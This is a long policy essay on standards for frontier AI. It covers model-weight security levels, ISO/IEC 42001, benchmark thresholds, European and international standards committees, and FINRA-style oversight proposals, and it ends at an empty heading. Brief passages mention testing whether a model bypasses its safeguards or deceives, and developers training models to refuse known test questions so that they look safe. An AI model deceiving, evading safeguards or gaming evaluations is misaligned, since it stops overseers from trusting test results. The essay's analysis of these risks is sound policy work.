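> A developer shall protect the weights of every model that it trained with more than 10²⁵ computing operations and whose weights it has not published.

Spending money is no longer enough to comply. The computing threshold, which is only an illustration, also settles which models are advanced enough, because training records can show whether a model meets it. But developers can no longer judge each model on its merits, and the threshold can miss a dangerous model that was trained efficiently or cover a harmless one. The committee could instead cover models with particular dangerous abilities, which is closer to the real concern, but someone, usually the developer, would have to test for those abilities.

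The draft still leaves open how much protection is enough. The definition of SL3 can settle that:

> The developer shall protect these weights well enough to stop criminal hacking groups and its own employees from copying them.

This is an outcome-based requirement, which fixes the goal and leaves the method to the company. A developer that thinks the risk is small can no longer settle for weaker security. *Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI* (Mitch, Malone and colleagues, 2025) compared American security rules in several industries and found that outcome-based requirements suit organisations that differ widely. A rule that every site with dangerous chemicals must have a fence, for example, makes little sense for a laboratory on an open university campus, where locks on one building would protect it better.

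It is hard to prove that a developer has met this requirement. A theft would show that it had failed, but several years without a known theft would not show that its security was adequate, because skilled intruders often go unnoticed for that long. Someone has to judge whether the security plan is good enough, and two assessors may disagree. The paperwork can also be a burden. Mitch and colleagues found that smaller American health-care providers struggled to complete the risk assessments required under flexible rules.

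The committee can reduce the room for judgement by naming measures:

> The developer shall keep the weights only on dedicated devices, let staff use the weights only through software that resists copying, and require two people to approve any exception.

These measures are adapted from RAND's list for SL3. Such requirements are called prescriptive, and an inspector can check most of them by looking at the devices, the software and the approval records. They also leave the least flexibility. Researchers who want to examine a model in a new way may have to wait for somebody to extend the software, and a company that invents a better defence gets no credit for it. One security expert also told Mitch and colleagues that companies under such rules tend to complete the checklist and assume they are secure. The payment-card industry's detailed security standard partly remedies these problems by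 letting a company use another method if it can show that the method achieves the same objective.

However, the committee could not copy the whole SL3 list. RAND says the list is neither a complete standard nor a compliance regime, and some of its entries, such as "general increased capacity" for the security team, are about as vague as the White House text.

Finally, the committee adds a deadline and a way to produce evidence:

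> The developer shall have these measures in place before anyone, including its own staff, uses the model. Every year it shall pay an outside team with access to its designs and code to try to steal the weights, and shall publish the date, scope and outcome within 60 days.

A company now breaches the requirement if its staff start using a model on 1 March and the copy-resistant software isn't ready until 1 April, even if nobody steals anything. The developer can no longer let researchers try a new model early, and it must say publicly if the outside team steals the weights. It can keep the team's methods secret so that the report doesn't help real thieves. A failed attempt shows only that this team could not steal the weights, so the choice of team matters, but it is still better evidence than the company's word. American defence contractors used to vouch for their own cybersecurity, until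 audits in 2019 found that some lacked basics such as multifactor login.

The newsletter *Closing the AI Security Gap* puts the security of frontier AI companies at roughly SL3. If that is right, an SL3 requirement would mainly stop the leading companies from weakening their security and force the others to catch up. It would do little about state hackers, because defending against them starts at SL4. RAND expects that level to require companies to sacrifice much more productivity and convenience.

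### A draft standard for the highest level

A separate nonprofit task force has tried to turn SL5 into a standard. Its preliminary draft, *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, March 2026), builds on a catalogue of security controls from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). Many of these controls contain blanks, such as how often an organisation must run a test, and the draft fills some of them in for AI developers. For instance, it sets the easily tested requirement that developers must install at least two encryption devices in a row, from different suppliers, wherever protected sites connect to each other.

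Thiergart and colleagues also let the developer decide which models are dangerous enough to need SL5 and how often to test whether someone could smuggle data out. The developer's own security chief or site security manager accredits the building, a role that government officials have for classified facilities. A company could follow the draft in full and protect no models by deciding that none of them needs SL5.

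They also don't set a number for one of their most important measures, a physical limit on how fast data can leave the area that holds the weights. Dividing the size of the weights by this limit gives the time a thief would need to copy them. At one megabyte per second, copying two terabytes of weights would take about 23 days. To make it take a year, the developer would have to cut the limit to about 63 kilobytes per second. At roughly four bytes per token, that would allow about 16,000 tokens of legitimate output per second, or about 300 simultaneous streams of text at 50 tokens per second each. A company with thousands of AI agents doing research could easily need more. RAND's experts argued heatedly about such limits, with some calling them very useful and cheap, and others ineffective and badly disruptive.

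A single limit for all developers would be easy to check but would suit few of them, because models differ in size and use. A committee could instead fix the minimum copying time, say one year, and let each developer calculate its own limit. Developers would still lose some flexibility, because the draft requires each protected area to sit in a single building and large transfers between areas to travel on encrypted physical media. Thiergart and colleagues accept that these rules might make it impossible to train one model across several distant sites.

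NIST is developing its own controls, *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems*, which will include a set for developers. That set is fourth in the publication plan (NIST, 2026). The project was renamed in October 2026 after an executive order replaced "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence" in federal usage. By late October, it had produced a concept paper and an outline for predictive AI, but no finished set of controls.

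RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) adapts the five levels to the know-how behind AI models. A company can lock away model weights because they are a file, but know-how is spread across code, documents and people's heads. Someone can pass on a valuable idea in a short conversation, which no limit on data transfer would stop. RAND calls these newer levels descriptive rather than prescriptive.

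### What an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate covers

The drafts above include both measures a company must take and an outcome it must achieve. Many AI standards require neither and instead cover how a company manages itself. The best known is ISO/IEC 42001, published in December 2023. To get certified, an organisation has to adopt an AI policy, assign responsibilities, assess the risks of its AI systems and their effects on people, decide how to address those risks and effects, audit itself and correct what goes wrong. An outside certification firm checks that it does this. Anthropic, for example, announced its certificate in January 2025.

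A management-system standard of this kind covers whether a company has a process and follows it. A performance standard sets a result that a model or safeguard must reach. For model weights, a management standard might require a written security procedure and a yearly review of it, while a performance standard might require that a skilled outside team fail to copy the weights. A company could meet the management standard even if its procedure did not keep the weights secure.

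Suppose a developer assesses whether its new AI model could help someone make a biological weapon. It uses a weak test, finds some risk, judges the risk acceptable under criteria it wrote itself, records the decision and releases the model. An auditor would find an assessment, a responsible manager and a signed decision, and could properly certify the company, because ISO/IEC 42001 sets no limit on what a model may be able to do and no point at which a company must stop. Anthropic's certificate under the standard therefore did not prevent the company from dropping its pause commitment in February 2026.

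The certificate still has some value, because a company with no process may never notice that a model is dangerous, and one that has to record its decisions leaves evidence for later investigators. The same standard can apply to a hospital that uses AI and to a company that trains frontier models, which helps explain why it contains so few specifics. *Industry AI “Standards” May Be a Good Band-Aid* (Gupta, 2024) reports that a database listed nearly 300 AI standards by April 2024. But it also cites two researchers at the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, who found that the AI standards from international bodies such as ISO lacked the concrete requirements usual in other fields.

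### Why thresholds for models are hard to measure

Performance standards for models need tests that people can trust. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* (July 2026) argues that there is no settled science of testing frontier models yet. It points to tests that stop being informative, results without any measure of uncertainty, and systems that change after the test. One of its three authors, Elham Tabassi, was NIST's chief AI adviser.

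A benchmark, or standard set of test questions, saturates when the best models get nearly everything right. Suppose a rule requires extra safeguards for any model that scores above 80% on questions about laboratory work with viruses. Once every new model scores 95%, the rule no longer separates models that could help an expert from those that could guide a beginner through the whole process. Developers will then say, perhaps rightly, that the test is too easy for a high score to show much, and someone will have to write a harder test.

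Uncertainty can make even a fresh test useless near the threshold. A model that gets 76 of 100 questions right seems to pass under the 80% rule, but those questions are only a sample of the ones testers could have asked. The standard error is √(0.76 × 0.24 / 100), or about 4.3 percentage points, so the 95% range runs from roughly 68% to 84%, and the model may well be above the threshold. With 2,500 questions, the range would narrow to between 74% and 78%, but experts take a long time to write good questions on dangerous biology. Many testers don't report such ranges. *Measuring What Matters* (2025), a review of 445 language-model benchmarks by Andrew Bean and colleagues, found that only about 16% came with uncertainty estimates or statistical tests.

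Good drafting can solve part of this problem. A requirement could count a model as below the threshold only if the whole range is below it. A range that crosses the threshold would then count against the developer, who would have a reason to pay for a bigger test. But adding questions won't help if they measure textbook knowledge when the danger lies in practical advice.

A developer may also train a model further, connect it to new tools or loosen its safeguards soon after it is tested. The requirement therefore has to specify when a model must be tested again, and the committee has to decide which changes are large enough to count. If every update counts, a company that updates its model weekly will be testing constantly, but if only a new model name counts, the company can make large changes under the old name without retesting.

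### Whether to wait for better tests

These problems support a serious argument against writing standards too early. Once a test is in a standard, developers train their models to do well on it, assessors build businesses around it, and any change needs a new round of agreement. The test may then stay in use for years after it stops being useful. For example, a 2020 independent review cited by Mitch and colleagues found that the US government had not updated its cybersecurity guidance for chemical plants in more than a decade, and that some plants no longer found it relevant. A decade is a very long time in AI. A bad threshold can also be worse than none, because a company that passes an outdated test can advertise its model as safe.

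The usual reply is to set process and reporting duties first and add thresholds later. A rule could already require developers to test for particular dangers before release, and to report which version they tested, how many questions they used, how uncertain the result is and what they changed afterwards. This doesn't require agreement on which score is dangerous, and the reports would give a committee the comparable results it needs to choose a threshold. The Council on Foreign Relations paper likewise treats the open questions about an American AI regulator as design requirements rather than reasons for delay.

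The reply is convincing but incomplete, because until the thresholds are set, a developer can test carefully, report honestly and still release a dangerous model. Companies would also have little reason to help set the thresholds quickly. A committee can limit the delay by writing in a deadline for setting each threshold or publishing its reasons for not doing so, and a date on which the threshold lapses unless the committee renews it.

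A committee could set some thresholds now. Security experts already agree on most of the measures needed to keep ordinary criminals away from model weights, so it could require those first. It has much less basis for setting a score at which a model becomes too dangerous to release.

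## How standards bodies write AI standards

Most formal standards go through the same steps, whichever body writes them. Someone proposes a project, and the body's members vote on whether to start it. A working group of experts drafts the text and revises it until nearly all of them can accept it. National standards institutes, such as DIN in Germany, then collect comments in their own countries and vote on the draft. If enough of them approve, the body publishes the standard and some years later decides whether to keep, revise or withdraw it.

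At ISO, each participating country has one vote. A draft passes if at least two thirds of the participating members that vote are in favour and no more than a quarter of all votes are against. Roberts and Ziosi, who interviewed 50 experts on AI standards for *Can we standardise the frontier of AI?* (2025), report that projects run for 18, 24 or 36 months. ISO typically revises a standard every five years, although *The Role of AI Safety Institutes in Contributing to International Standards* (2024) notes that a committee can begin a revision at any time.

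This is slow compared with AI development. Suppose an ISO committee had started work on a standard for language models in March 2023, when OpenAI released GPT-4, and had taken the full 36 months. The standard would have come out in March 2026, and its first routine revision would be due in 2031.

### The first standard for the EU's AI Act

The European standard EN 18286 is a good example of the process because its dates are public. It sets requirements for how companies that provide high-risk AI systems, such as those used in hiring or policing, manage quality throughout a system's life. CEN and CENELEC wrote it through JTC 21, the joint AI committee they set up in June 2021.

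| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| May 2023 | The European Commission asks CEN and CENELEC for AI standards, including this one |
| February 2025 | The Commission reviews the drafts of all the requested standards |
| October 2025 | CEN and CENELEC shorten the procedure and prepare to open the public enquiry on the draft |
| 12 July 2026 | CEN and CENELEC adopt the standard |
| 14 October 2026 | The EU's Official Journal cites it, which gives it legal weight |
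| 2 December 2027 | The first duties for high-risk systems begin to apply |

CEN-CENELEC adopted its quality management standard for the EU AI Act 38 months after the request, based on the dates in Smith's *prEN 18286, Artificial Intelligence* and Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes*. That is slightly longer than ISO's slowest track, though ISO starts counting only after its members approve a project.

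JTC 21 could not simply copy an existing standard. In February 2026, the European Commission told the European Ombudsman that it had considered ISO/IEC 42001 for the same purpose and found it unsuitable, because the international standard and the AI Act had different aims and used "risk" in different senses. A dozen officials who reviewed the committee's own drafts in February 2025 found problems with the level of detail in the technical requirements, the scope of each standard and how the standards fitted together.

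The AI Act's main rules for high-risk systems were due to apply in August 2026, but it was clear well before then that the standards would be late. Adam Leon Smith, who chairs the AIQI Consortium, described heated disputes among the committee's hundreds of experts over working methods, participation rules and governance. He thought the disputes reflected a real conflict between meeting the deadline and producing a sound text that most people could accept. In another post, Smith listed further reasons for the delay, including that the standards bodies had limited resources and that no existing international project covered some of the AI Act's requirements.

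In October 2025, CEN and CENELEC decided to let the most urgent AI standards skip the final vote if the public enquiry went well. CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) calls this an exceptional and temporary measure. When a standard skips the vote, the committee deals with comments from the enquiry only in the next version, so a consumer group that finds a serious gap in the draft may see the standard published with the gap still there. CEN and CENELEC also assigned a smaller group to finish the most delayed drafts. According to CMS, a law firm, several committee members warned that the changes could undermine consensus.

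The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), dated four days before CEN and CENELEC adopted EN 18286, postponed the rules for high-risk systems. They will now apply to uses such as hiring and policing from December 2027, and to AI safety components in regulated products from August 2028. According to Mondaq's *EU AI Act News* (2026), the delay was meant to allow time for standards and other support. EN 18286 was the first standard in the set. When CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) announced its publication that July, the standards on risk management, cybersecurity and logging were still to come.

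### Who is working on frontier models

As of late 2026, none of the formal bodies appears to have published a standard for the severe risks of frontier models. JTC 21 has not tried to, because the Commission's request covers high-risk systems and the EU handles general-purpose models through its code of practice.

The main international committee for AI standards is SC 42, which ISO and the IEC have run jointly since 2017. In 2025 it had 45 participating countries and 25 observers. Most of its work deals with AI in general. It published its standard vocabulary in 2022, and three years later an amendment defining "generative AI" (ISO/IEC, 2025) was still a draft. In a vote that closed on 9 December 2025, members considered a proposal for a standard on evaluating large language models, which would cover testing, bias, risk management and security. But according to the summary in the Serbian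 standards institute's catalogue (ISS, *ISO/IEC NP 26200*), the proposal excludes proprietary models, including those behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. Even if members approved it and chose the fastest track, the standard would not appear before about June 2027.

In the United States, NIST mostly writes guidance and preparatory texts, which private standards bodies can then take up. Its Center for AI Standards and Innovation, formerly the US AI Safety Institute, also tests frontier models, which gives NIST practical knowledge that most committees lack. In 2024 NIST listed testing methods and incident response plans among subjects that were urgent and ready for standards, but it thought methods for explaining what happens inside a model needed more basic research first. Progress has been slow at NIST too, and its planned security controls for AI developers were still unfinished in late October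 2026.

IEEE, the engineers' association behind the Wi-Fi standard, published a standard on bias in algorithms in 2024. By mid-2025 it was working on another, P3419, with criteria for evaluating large language models. IEEE works internationally, but a disproportionate share of its participants are based in the United States.

China has moved faster. In February 2024 its national cybersecurity standards committee, TC260, published security requirements for generative AI services, about six months after the government's rules for those services took effect. The requirements include numerical thresholds. For example, a provider needs a bank of at least 2,000 test questions, and its model must refuse at least 95% of a set of questions it ought to refuse. China issued a national standard on the same subject in April 2025. A committee that answers to the government and needs no foreign votes can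 set thresholds quickly, but these mainly concern forbidden content, which is easier to test for than help with a biological weapon.

The Frontier Model Forum, the developers' own association, often covers the hardest subjects first. In 2025 it published technical reports on topics such as testing for dangerous abilities and setting risk thresholds. Roberts and Ziosi found that documents like these often work much as formal standards do, and that the groups producing them are quicker and closer to the companies than formal standards bodies are. The Forum's members can write about frontier models from experience, but they are also writing about how strictly to judge themselves, with no public enquiry or national ballot to stop them from leaving out an expensive safeguard.

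### Cihon's case for international standards

Much of the interest in using these bodies for AI safety goes back to *Standards for AI Governance* (Cihon, 2019), a report for the Center for the Governance of AI at Oxford. Cihon feared that countries would attract AI companies by regulating them lightly. He thought international standards could counter this because ways of spreading them already existed. World Trade Organization rules encourage countries to base technical regulations on international standards, governments write standards into law, and buyers ask suppliers for certificates. Standards could also build trust between rivals, since a laboratory that publicly commits to one reveals something about its practices without publishing its research.

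Cihon's evidence came from other fields. By 2017, organisations in 159 countries held nearly 40,000 certificates for ISO's information security standard. ISO's environmental management standard had over 360,000 certificates in 171 countries, although certification could cost more than $100,000 per site. These figures show that ISO standards can be adopted in many countries, but they don't measure how much the standards improved security or reduced pollution. Cihon accepted that the environmental standard had not solved the larger environmental problems.

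Cihon also explained why safety standards would be harder to get adopted than Wi-Fi. Manufacturers adopt the Wi-Fi standard willingly because a device that cannot connect is worth less. A pollution standard needs enforcement because companies are tempted to free-ride, and AI developers face the same temptation with extra safety testing. Cihon thought the problem would be worst for standards on basic research, which is far from commercial sale, and expected no such standards to emerge without a concerted effort.

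So far, his warnings have proved more accurate than his hopes. In 2019 he found the leading AI laboratories conspicuously absent from standards work. Six years later, people whom Roberts and Ziosi interviewed said that OpenAI and several other developers of advanced AI were still largely absent. These companies have no tradition of taking part and little reason to start, because their models work well without a common standard. Buyers have also put little pressure on them. A large retailer can force its suppliers to get certified, but general-purpose AI has customers in every industry, and few of them are big enough to do the same.

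Governments have used standards in law, as Cihon expected, but the EU's use of them has not spread a common international rule. The EU rejected ISO/IEC 42001 for its quality management requirement and ordered its own standard. World trade rules give countries wide latitude to do this when they find an international standard ineffective or inappropriate. A developer that sells in several regions may therefore have to follow both standards.

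One of his smaller recommendations was that the Partnership on AI, a nonprofit with members from industry and civil society, become an official partner of the standards committees. The Partnership does now have that status at SC 42.

There is still a good argument for the formal bodies, slow as they are. They settle disputes by technical argument, small countries get a vote, and no single developer can withdraw a requirement when a competitor catches up. The Frontier Model Forum's members, by contrast, can revise their reports whenever they agree to. Slow procedures help keep a correct requirement in place, but they are a serious problem while nobody is sure what the requirement should be.

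### Who sits on the committees

A technical committee that writes rules with legal effect has considerable political power, so it matters who its members work for. Outsiders cannot easily find this out for JTC 21. The Commission told the Ombudsman that it had no official statistics. The committee's online platform shows which national institute appointed each expert but not who employs them, and only people with a login can open its documents.

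The Ombudsman's inquiry followed a complaint from Corporate Europe Observatory, a campaign group, which argued that a few large companies dominated the work. The Commission replied with the results of a questionnaire that a JTC 21 task group launched in March 2025. According to the results, civil society organisations, public authorities, academics and independents make up more than half of the experts.

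This evidence is weaker than it sounds because the results are on the same closed platform, so the public cannot check how many experts answered or how they described themselves. "Independents" could include consultants with corporate clients, and Corporate Europe Observatory had asked that consultants disclose whom they represent. A headcount also doesn't measure influence. One of Roberts and Ziosi's interviewees contrasted well-paid experts who spend 80 hours a week on standards with civil society representatives who struggle to find five hours. Another estimated that a newcomer needs more than 18 months to become comfortable with the process.

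Several interviewees also said that large technology companies place experts in more than one national committee. This can weaken ISO's one-vote-per-country rule as a safeguard, because a company with offices in ten countries can try to influence ten votes. Countries in the Global South send much smaller delegations and often abstain. The interviews can't establish how often any of this changes a standard's text. They focused on standards for fairness in language models, and Roberts and Ziosi note that people who write standards have an interest in promoting their own institutions. But the interviewees' accounts are consistent with the costs of taking part, which a company like Microsoft can easily afford but are a heavy burden for a small charity.

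Public-interest groups hold positions in JTC 21. Small Business Standards, which represents smaller companies, leads the working group responsible for EN 18286. The European Trade Union Confederation (ETUC) leads the task group on inclusiveness, and the consumer organisation ANEC has experts in every working group. CEN-CENELEC's *First Standard Approved under the AI Act* (2026) reports that ANEC contributed to EN 18286 from the beginning. The environmental coalition ECOS mostly monitors the work.

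The Commission argues that industry has to play a central part because it has the technical knowledge and will have to use the standards. This is reasonable, since a committee without industry would probably write requirements that nobody could carry out. But having many industry experts doesn't guarantee the right expertise. If established technology companies send large teams and some frontier developers send nobody, a committee can have too much corporate influence and still know too little about frontier models.

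### Closed meetings and paid texts

CEN-CENELEC's rules restrict working documents to the bodies that take part. Corporate Europe Observatory wanted the committee to publish its minutes and its members' affiliations, as the Commission's own expert groups must. The Commission objected that those groups also ban conflicts of interest, and that such a ban would exclude every company that makes AI systems from the committee. That is a good argument against the ban, but the committee could still publish its experts' employers without excluding anyone. The Commission also argued that releasing preparatory documents would harm CEN-CENELEC's commercial interests. That may be true of draft texts, but it is hard to see how a list of employers would reduce sales of a standard.

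The Ombudsman closed the case on 25 November 2026. The European Ombudsman's *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability* (2026) reports that she found no maladministration and that the Commission reviews the standards meaningfully before approving them. She still encouraged the Commission to press the standards bodies to be more open and suggested several ways to do so. Because these are only suggestions, the rules on minutes and affiliations stay as they are unless the Commission or the standards bodies change them.

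Readers often have to pay for the standards as well. DIN (2026) listed the draft of EN 18286 at €149.80 and up. Developers can easily afford this, but a researcher or journalist comparing a dozen standards could spend well over €1,000. ISO and the IEC also charge for most of their standards and rely on the income, so free access would require other funding. In March 2024 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that an overriding public interest justifies access to harmonised standards because they form part of EU law. The Commission applies the ruling only after a standard has been cited in the Official Journal, which is too late for the public to influence its content.

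### Proposals for repair

*The Role of AI Safety Institutes in Contributing to International Standards* proposes that government safety institutes, such as those of Britain and Japan, should contribute much more. They have technical staff, can bring together people from industry and research in their own countries, and don't depend on selling standards. The paper compares three groups of countries in which they could work:

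| Group | Speed of response | Legitimacy | Expertise | Example of a suitable standard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Signatories of the 2024 Seoul Declaration, such as the US, UK and Japan | High | Low | High | Safety thresholds for frontier models |
| The US and China, perhaps with the other signatories | Medium | Medium | High | Plans for responding to incidents |
| All members of SC 42 | Low | High | Low | Shared methods for explaining models |

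The ratings are judgements, not measurements, but the trade-off is real. A few like-minded countries could agree on a threshold fairly quickly, but others would have little reason to accept it. There is little sign yet that the safety institutes have taken up a formal role. ISO lists 29 outside organisations in liaison with SC 42. They include the World Economic Forum and MLCommons, which develops benchmarks, but not the Frontier Model Forum or any safety institute. Institute staff can still join through their countries' delegations.

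NIST's "zero drafts" are meant to save time at the start by giving a standards body a concrete text to work on. NIST writes a preliminary version, collects comments from anyone interested and passes the result to the standards body. China's security requirements similarly began as a committee document, which companies could use for over a year before the national standard came out. A zero draft doesn't shorten the ballots, however. Some civil society representatives told Roberts and Ziosi that commenting on drafts gives them little influence unless they can take part fully in the committee.

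ISO's own shortcut, the Publicly Available Specification, lets an outside organisation write a text and submit it for approval. The Frontier Model Forum's reports might be candidates for this procedure. Roberts and Ziosi warn that such procedures are still slow for AI and increase the risk of corporate capture, because the text gets less scrutiny. A zero draft from a public institute carries less risk of capture because the institute has no models to sell.

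Funding would help with participation, and the EU already provides some. On average, it pays about €1.37 million a year to ANEC, €833,000 to ECOS, €366,000 to ETUC and €1.65 million to Small Business Standards. The total of roughly €4.2 million has to cover all kinds of standards, including those for toys and machinery as well as AI. Roberts and Ziosi recommend small, continuing grants for academics and for participants from the Global South.

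How long the funding for participants lasts matters. Interviewees complained that efforts to include more people had slowed the work, because newcomers reopened questions that the group had nearly settled. A grant that pays for a few meetings may make this worse. One that pays the same person for three years would give them enough time to learn the work and then contribute.

Roberts and Ziosi's main proposal is that ISO and similar bodies standardise established matters, such as how a company organises risk management, and leave new technical questions to faster groups like safety institutes and industry associations. For instance, a formal standard might require a developer to test for dangerous abilities, while a separate specification would name the tests and would be updated whenever they became too easy. *Safety Frameworks and Standards* (Ziosi, Gealy and colleagues, 2025) begins to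 connect the two kinds of document by comparing developers' safety frameworks with existing standards.

This is probably the most realistic plan, since it does not require ISO to work quickly. But the specification would determine how strict the standard is in practice. If the Frontier Model Forum wrote the specification alone, developers would choose their own tests and could still advertise that they follow an international standard. The division works only if someone who doesn't sell models helps write the specification, so the absence of the safety institutes from SC 42's list of partners matters.

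## Industry-run standards under government supervision

Developers are less likely to write themselves an easy test if a government agency can reject it. Self-regulatory organisations are based on this idea. An industry funds the organisation, which writes and enforces rules for its members under the supervision of a government agency. The best-known American example is the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which oversees stockbrokers. In the summer of 2026, several heads of AI companies and part of the Trump administration wanted something similar for frontier AI, but the accord that six companies signed at the White House that September was much weaker.

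### How FINRA regulates stockbrokers

FINRA is a private non-profit organisation, but brokerage firms have to belong to it. To sell securities to the American public, they must register with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the federal agency for financial markets, and join a registered securities association, and FINRA is currently the only one. At the end of 2024 it had more than 3,250 member firms.

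A new firm must apply to FINRA before it can do business with the public. FINRA reviews its plans and its systems for supervising staff, and looks for people with a history of misconduct. The firm goes through a similar review if it changes owners or adds a line of business. FINRA then inspects it at least every four years, and as often as every year if its business is risky. The firm must also hold enough capital and have an independent audit each year.

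FINRA writes its own rules, with advice from 13 standing committees, but the SEC has to approve them, usually after a period for public comment. According to FINRA's *Serving Investors and Members* (2024), the SEC also regularly examines FINRA, and the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, reviews the SEC's oversight of FINRA every three years.

Member firms and other private sources pay for all this, so it costs taxpayers nothing. A regulator that depends on fines for income has a reason to impose more of them, so FINRA accounts for fines separately, and its board can approve spending them only for specified purposes. FINRA's *Report on Use of 2025 Fine Monies* lists $27.7 million for better tools for examinations, investigations and disciplinary cases.

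A firm that breaks the rules may have to pay a fine or compensate its customers. In serious cases FINRA can expel it, which ends its business with the public. FINRA's *Key Statistics* for 2024 show $75.6 million in fines and surrendered profits, four expelled firms and 182 people barred from the industry. ThinkAdvisor (2026) reports that the law firm Eversheds Sutherland, which counts cases differently, found 431 disciplinary actions in 2025, 22% fewer than the year before. Fines rose to $75 million, but according to InvestmentNews' *FINRA last year continued its decline in regulatory actions against broker-dealers*, they would have fallen by 15% without a single $26 million fine against Robinhood Securities.

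### Who controls FINRA

At the start of 2026, FINRA's board had 12 seats for members of the public, 10 for the industry and one for its chief executive. Public members cannot have significant business ties to brokers. Bureaucracy Times' *FINRA Seeks to Reverse Public-Majority Governance Rules* (2026) traces the public majority to a 1996 scandal. The SEC found that FINRA's predecessor had failed to oversee the Nasdaq stock market properly, and that market makers had gained undue influence over how it regulated them. The predecessor had to accept 14 reforms, including independent representation on its board.

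On 2 November 2026 FINRA asked the SEC to approve an industry majority on its board. The board would shrink, and industry members would outnumber public ones by one or two, although the audit committee would keep its public majority. FINRA argues that the old conflict of interest ended when its predecessor gave up Nasdaq in 2006, and that professional staff control enforcement decisions. The point about Nasdaq is fair, but brokers still fund FINRA and would still benefit from lenient rules. FINRA cannot make the change without the SEC's approval, a safeguard that a trade association such as the Frontier Model Forum doesn't have. The strength of that safeguard depends on how strict the SEC's commissioners want to be.

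Critics have long thought FINRA too lenient. *A FINRA for AI* (Kahn, 2026) cites FINRA's former enforcement chief, Brad Bennett, who said that some large brokerages find it cheaper to pay an occasional multimillion-dollar fine than to follow the rules. FINRA gained the power to label high-risk firms as "restricted", to warn off investors, but labelled none in the first year. SLCG Economic Consulting, which advises law firms in securities cases, found at least 13 firms that it thought deserved the label. SLCG has a commercial interest in disputes with brokers, so its count should be treated with some caution, but even if only half of those firms deserved the label, it would seem odd that FINRA applied it to none.

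### Hassabis's Frontier AI Standards Body

Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, proposed a version of FINRA for AI in *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age* on 14 July 2026. The "Standards Body" would operate under federal oversight, with independent technical experts and representatives of open-source AI on its board. The industry would provide most of its funding. The body would need a lot of money to compete with AI companies for staff and pay for large amounts of computing.

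The body would choose a set of benchmarks and count any model that scored above certain thresholds as frontier-class. This could catch efficiently trained models that a computing threshold would miss. The standards would apply to foreign and open models but exempt weaker models from start-ups and universities.

Under Hassabis's proposal, developers would at first voluntarily share their models for review "up to 30 days before release". Kahn summarizes this as "at least 30 days", which would be a much stronger promise. Under Hassabis's wording, a developer that shares its model two days before launch could claim to have taken part.

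During the review, the body would test what the model can do in cybersecurity, biology and other high-risk fields, working with federal agencies and the US National Laboratories where national security is involved. It would also test whether a model that acts on its own tries to bypass its safeguards or shows signs of deception. Hassabis also proposes that it check for good practices, such as watermarks on AI-generated images and written reasoning that people can read. Developers would work with the body to fix any critical weaknesses found after release.

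Hassabis wants the body to revise the tests perhaps every three months and drop those that have become too easy. Developers would help write the first tests. Later the body would write its own and keep them from developers, so that nobody could train a model on the questions. Secrecy matters even more for tests of dangerous abilities than for ordinary exams, because a developer that knows the questions could train its model to refuse exactly those. If a test asked about a virus, for example, the model could refuse that question and look safe while still answering a slightly different one about the same virus.

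Hassabis proposes that once the review process has proved "effective and robust", frontier models would have to pass it before developers could offer them in the United States. He doesn't give a date for this step or say who would decide when the process is good enough. If developers had a say in that decision, they would have good reason to keep finding flaws in the process. Yoshua Bengio told Kahn's readers that he understood the practical case for starting voluntarily, but wanted "a clear and precise roadmap" to a compulsory system and independent audits of whether companies met the standards.

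FINRA is an imperfect model for the review itself because it mostly supervises how firms behave and seldom vets an investment before it goes on sale. A drug regulator is a closer comparison because it reviews the evidence for each product before sale. But compulsory membership, as at FINRA, would make it harder for developers to free-ride on each other's caution. Hassabis suggests that the body could coordinate a slowdown among frontier developers if the danger became serious enough; a purely voluntary body could only request one.

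### The Treasury plan and what became of it

Hassabis's timing was good. In June 2026 the government had imposed export controls on Anthropic that led it to temporarily disable its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models, and OpenAI had made significant changes at the government's request before releasing its Sol model. Both companies thought the government had overreacted. On 17 July, Eastland and Cook reported in *US considers creating Finra-like watchdog to vet advanced AI models* that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had helped develop a plan for a more predictable system. The plan would create an independent AI regulator that reported to the SEC. AI companies would help set its safety standards, as would Wall Street firms, which were worried about AI-assisted hacking.

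The SEC regulates financial markets, so it seems an odd supervisor for AI models. The reason for choosing it is probably legal. Kahn points out that it is the only federal agency with explicit authority to delegate powers to a self-regulatory organisation and oversee it. But securities law requires brokers to join FINRA, and training an AI model is not selling securities. The president could perhaps set up a voluntary body by executive order, but he would almost certainly need Congress to make membership compulsory.

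Many of the people the body would regulate liked the idea. Microsoft's chief executive Satya Nadella endorsed Hassabis's proposal, and Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk of xAI both called it thoughtful. David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser, who usually opposes regulation, preferred it to direct government regulation of frontier AI.

Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, told Trump that he opposed the proposed FINRA-style AI watchdog when Trump called him in the week of 17 August, according to The Tribune's *Mark Zuckerberg voice concern over proposed FINRA-style AI watchdog*, which relays reporting by Politico. One person briefed on the call said Zuckerberg had asked Trump only to appoint people who shared the president's light-touch approach, not to drop the plan. In an essay that month, Zuckerberg argued that delaying a model by even a month would add significant risk to America's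 lead over China. A review of up to 30 days could cause such a delay if developers waited for the result.

The administration had meanwhile drafted an executive order to create a self-regulatory organisation and circulated it internally, but the order then stalled, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Executive Order for New AI Regulator Stalls*. The plan was still under review on 4 September. Later that month the White House and the companies settled for an accord that creates no regulator, and the timetable they agreed in December does not mention one. Zuckerberg's call may have contributed, but the public evidence doesn't show how much.

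Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, favours a federal agency that could block the release of a dangerous model. Hassabis's proposed body could also keep a model off the American market in its compulsory stage. The main differences are who pays the examiners and who can overrule them. A federal agency would depend on Congress for its budget, rather than on developers' fees, and probably on the president for its leadership. Anthropic's experience in June showed that political officials can act abruptly too.

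### What the companies signed on 29 September

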